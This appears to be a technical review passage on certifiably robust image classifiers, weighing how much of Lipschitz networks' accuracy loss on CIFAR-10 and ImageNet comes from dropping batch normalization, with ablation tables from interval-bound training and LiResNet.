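Loose certificates explain only part of the loss. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, CHORD LiResNet had 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 78.1% and 82.3%, so a perfect certificate would add at most 4.2 points. The gap in clean accuracy between it and the ResNet-18 is larger, at 7.8 points, and a better certificate could not reduce it.

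### Signal size in deep networks

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, calculated how fast the signal shrinks without normalization in two kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer, almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) and SLL. An AOL layer replaces its weight matrix $W$ by

$$WT^{-1/2},\qquad T_{ii}=\sum_j\big|(W^\top W)_{ij}\big| ,$$

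where $T$ is diagonal. SLL includes extra learned parameters in $T$, but the two formulas agree when those parameters all equal 1, the starting value in the analysis.

In ordinary networks, suitably large random weights keep the signal from shrinking at the start of training. Larger weights have no effect here because doubling $W$ quadruples $T$ and leaves $WT^{-1/2}$ unchanged.

Without normalization, the signal shrinks as it passes through a chain of square 1-Lipschitz layers with ReLUs. A 1-Lipschitz matrix cannot lengthen a vector. At initialization, the ReLU also halves the mean square of its inputs, because it sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero. Without biases, the variance therefore falls by at least half per layer, or by a factor of at least a million over 20 layers.

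AOL layers shrink it much faster, because their rescaling is cautious when the columns of $W$ are not perpendicular. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $d$ outputs and normally distributed weights, Juston and colleagues multiply the variance by

$$\frac{n}{2d+2(n-1)\,c_d},\qquad c_d=\frac{2\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2\right)}\approx 0.8\sqrt d .$$

With 64 inputs and outputs, this factor is 0.069, so the variance falls about fifteenfold per layer; with 2,048, it falls about 74-fold. The formula replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which is inaccurate for layers with very few outputs. For one output and many inputs, it gives 0.79, but the exact factor is 0.5. In simulations with ten times as many outputs as inputs, the formula matched the sampled weights.

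Random biases can restore the variance of the output, but in a deep network almost all of that variance then comes from the biases, and the output hardly depends on the input. Biases also don't stop the gradients from shrinking by a similar factor at each layer during backpropagation.

The analysis covers only the start of training in plain chains of layers, and Juston and colleagues leave residual networks to future work. The SLL network in the table has residual connections and did train. Orthogonal layers with MaxMin activations also avoid the problem.

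An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how much a shortcut helps in trained networks. They compared three kinds of block in otherwise identical networks without normalization. The figures are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Blocks | Plain convolution | Ordinary residual block | Linear residual block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

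The linear block, which gives LiResNet its name, computes

$$x+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\,\beta\odot\mathrm{Conv}(x),$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks and $\beta$ holds one learned multiplier per channel. The activation function comes after the addition. The shortcut and the branch are therefore both linear, and together they form a single convolution whose norm the auditor can bound directly. If the branch computes $-0.5x$, the usual bound of one plus the branch's constant is 1.5, but the block as a whole computes $0.5x$ and has a constant of 0.5. An ordinary residual block has an activation inside the branch, so its two parts cannot merge in this way.

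The plain networks became less accurate with depth and then failed to train. This is consistent with a shrinking signal, though Hu and colleagues did not measure the signal. LiResNet, which uses linear residual blocks, still trained at 36 blocks, but its certified accuracy levelled off at 66.9% from 30 blocks on. A failure to train deep networks therefore does not explain the accuracy that LiResNet still loses.

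### Channel scale, input scale and regularization

Batch normalization also brings every channel to a similar size before applying its gain. LiResNet doesn't do this automatically. Its multipliers $\beta$ let the network enlarge a weak channel, but the Lipschitz bound includes them, so enlarging a channel can reduce the certified radius.

Without layer normalization, a transformer loses its near-invariance to the scale of a single input. Dropping batch normalization from a convolutional network has no such effect, because batch normalization does not provide this invariance at inference.

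This invariance has limited value for certification. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for an image $x$ and for $cx$ for every positive $c$. If a perturbation $\delta$ changes the decision at $x$, then $\delta/2$ changes it at $x/2$. Halving an image's contrast therefore halves its distance from the decision boundary, which limits any valid certified radius. Invariance can still help the network classify faint images correctly.

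Hu and colleagues warn that removing layer normalization from a transformer may seriously reduce its performance, but attention was a bigger problem in their own Lipschitz transformers. With a Lipschitz version of attention, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%. Replacing attention with a layer that mixes image positions by fixed weights raised it to 62.6%, and then making the residual feedforward blocks linear raised it to 63.3%. A LiResNet of the same depth and width reached 66.3%. None of these models used layer normalization, so the six-point gain from the first change came from removing attention.

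Batch normalization can also regularize a network, because its batch statistics add noise during training. Certified networks may need this less. Menon and colleagues describe Lipschitz margin training as itself a strong regularizer. When they tried dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.6 in LipShiFT, the highest rate gave the lowest clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy was highest at that same rate, but this is not good evidence that dropout helps, because LipShiFT's Lipschitz bound includes an unproven factor of one minus the dropout rate. At a dropout rate of 0.6, this factor makes every certified radius 2.5 times as large. Menon and colleagues attribute the higher certified accuracy to it. The same caution applies to LipShiFT's certified accuracy in the table above.

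LiResNet, however, benefited from more varied training data. Adding generated images raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points and its clean accuracy by 0.8. Noise from batch statistics might provide some of the same benefit. Layers that only subtract the batch mean, such as BatchCentering, also add this noise, so a certified network can have it without dividing by a standard deviation.

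Certified networks train slowly. LiResNet took 800 passes through the training data on CIFAR-10 and 400 on ImageNet, and the two largest LipShiFT models had not converged after 800. It is unclear how much of this is due to missing normalization, because certified training also raises its target radius gradually. In LiResNet, the target starts at a tenth of the test radius and reaches twice the test radius halfway through training.

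### Interval-bound training with batch normalization

The clearest ablation of normalization comes from interval bound propagation training, a form of certified training that keeps the normalization layers and minimizes a loss computed from the intervals of possible scores. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang et al., 2021) recommends batch normalization after every convolutional and hidden fully connected layer. Earlier networks trained this way used it after only some layers or not at all.

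The main argument for keeping normalization is that it makes it harder for training to switch ReLUs off. If a ReLU's input interval lies entirely below zero, its output is always zero, so its output interval has no width. If the input interval lies entirely above zero, the ReLU passes on the full width. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by making ReLUs inactive, but a network with too many inactive ReLUs has little capacity left to classify images. Normalization counteracts this by subtracting the mean, which moves the input intervals back towards zero.

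Shi and colleagues separated the two operations of batch normalization in a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The certificate allows every input value to change by up to 8/255. The table gives their error rates as accuracies:

| Subtract mean | Divide by standard deviation | Active ReLUs | Inactive ReLUs | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 7.4% | 90.6% | 42.6% | 30.1% |
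| yes | no | 13.5% | 84.7% | 44.6% | 31.9% |
| no | yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 45.6% | 32.2% |
| yes | yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 48.3% | 34.4% |

Centring alone recovered 1.8 of the 4.3 points of certified accuracy that the whole layer added, and division alone recovered 2.1. A network that keeps only centring therefore loses some certified accuracy, at least under this kind of training. The experiment does not show whether division helps by equalizing the channels or by controlling the signal's overall size, since it does both. Shi and colleagues conjecture that division makes optimization easier and so makes the network less likely to switch ReLUs off.

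The placement of batch normalization also affects certified accuracy. In networks trained for 160 epochs without the other improvements, adding batch normalization only after the convolutions raised certified accuracy from 30.6% to 30.8%. Adding it after the hidden fully connected layer as well raised accuracy to 33.0%. After 70 epochs, networks with batch normalization in both places were only 0.3 points better than networks without it, so in this experiment batch normalization helped more with longer training.

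The paper's other improvements are a new initialization and two penalties, one for wide intervals and one for an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs. Without batch normalization, they did not raise certified accuracy, which was 30.1% with them and 30.6% without them. Shi and colleagues explain that a network without batch normalization can lower the penalty on wide intervals by making all its outputs small. This narrows the intervals but also shrinks the margins, so it does not help certification, just as scaling down the scores does not improve a Lipschitz certificate.

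Batch normalization can also loosen the bounds. With a gain of 1, it widens a channel's interval whenever the standard deviation is below 1. The new initialization makes this likely because it produces small activations, which batch normalization then enlarges. For a layer with $n$ inputs, it draws weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which keeps the average interval width steady without batch normalization.

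The initialization still tightened the bounds. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the ratio of the average interval width at the last layer to that at the input was 11.6 with the initialization and 16.3 without it. A wider interval is not always worse, since the differences between images may have grown by the same factor.

### Why intervals tolerate large scale factors

With interval bounds, one extreme scale factor widens one channel's interval instead of multiplying the bound for the whole layer. Suppose two channels arrive with intervals of half-width 0.01, batch normalization has scale factors 1 and 95, and the next filter has weights 1 and 0.01. The filter's output interval has half-width

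$$0.01\times1\times1+0.01\times95\times0.01=0.0195 .$$

A product bound that treats the layers separately multiplies the length of the longest perturbation in the box, 0.0141, by 95 and by the filter's norm of about 1. The result is 1.34, nearly 70 times as large. Folding the scale factors into the filter removes the excess in this example, but a product over many folded layers can still be loose.

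Interval bounds are loose because they ignore that the same perturbation affects all channels, and instead add up the worst case of every input. With a common random initialization, each layer with $n$ inputs multiplies the average interval width by $\sqrt n/4$, or about 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. Interval bounds are useful mainly for networks trained with them.

The two kinds of certificate also cover different perturbations. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, twelve times the radius used for LiResNet. But the interval certificate covers only a box, and the largest Euclidean ball that fits inside it has radius 0.031. The certified accuracies of 34.4% and 78.1% therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

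A fairer comparison is with the networks of infinity-distance neurons by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, which subtract stored means but never divide. For the same box, Shi and colleagues report 35.1% certified accuracy for these networks after 800 epochs, against 35.0% for their own best run after 160. When they shortened the infinity-distance networks' training to 160 epochs, certified accuracy was 31.6%. The two designs differ in much more than normalization, but a certified network without division can evidently match batch-normalized interval training if it is trained for long enough.

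All the ablations come from one architecture on one dataset in 2021. Batch normalization also raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a related method that uses tighter linear bounds early in training, from 32.0% to 33.1%. Methods with tighter bounds put less pressure on ReLUs to become inactive, so batch normalization may help them less.

### How much of the gap comes from missing normalization

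Networks without a Lipschitz constraint lose little accuracy when normalization is removed. In Galloway and colleagues' comparison, removing batch normalization lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points for a VGG8 on CIFAR-10 and clean top-5 accuracy by 1.1 points for a VGG-16 on ImageNet. NoFrost, the normalizer-free ResNet of Wang and colleagues, reached 74.06% on ImageNet even with adversarial training, while the Lipschitz-constrained LiResNet reached 45.6%. Neither network normalizes its activations, so the lack of normalization alone cannot explain the 28-point gap. The constraint may not explain all of it either, because the two networks also differ in architecture.

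In a better-controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes, once with an ordinary loss and once with their robust loss at a target radius of 1. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered the ordinary version's accuracy by about 10 points and the robust version's clean and certified accuracy by about 30 points each. Neither version had normalization, so the extra 20 points must come from the robust training.

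Removing normalization can lower a certified network's clean accuracy by more than one point. An unconstrained network can make up for the missing division by the standard deviation with larger weights, but a Lipschitz constraint limits them. Removing batch normalization from Gouk and colleagues' constrained VGG19 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 points on CIFAR-100. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' ResNet-18 had about 2.5 points lower clean accuracy without the layer than in the jointly clipped version that kept it, and their DLA networks hardly trained without it.

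Results from the same ResNet-18 suggest that a low Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy much. With every layer clipped to a norm of about 1 and no batch normalization, its accuracy was less than 3 points below the unclipped network's. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can classify an image correctly by a tiny margin, but a certified radius of 0.141 requires a margin of at least 0.2. Training must also produce that margin, which probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy.

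Results from interval-bound training are similar. Shi and colleagues trained the same batch-normalized network for different box sizes. Clean accuracy was 66.8% for changes of up to 2/255 per value, 48.3% for 8/255 and 36.7% for 16/255. Enlarging the box from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 18.5 points, while removing batch normalization at 8/255 lowered it by 5.7 points.

CHORD LiResNet is 7.8 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. Removing normalization lowers accuracy by 0.8 points in the unconstrained VGG8 and 2.5 points in the clipped ResNet-18. If the effect on LiResNet is similar, missing normalization accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the gap. The networks differ in architecture and training data, so the true share could lie outside this range. A direct test would train LiResNet for the same radius without normalization, with BatchCentering,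 and with centring plus one stored scale for all channels. The bound would include each layer's constant.
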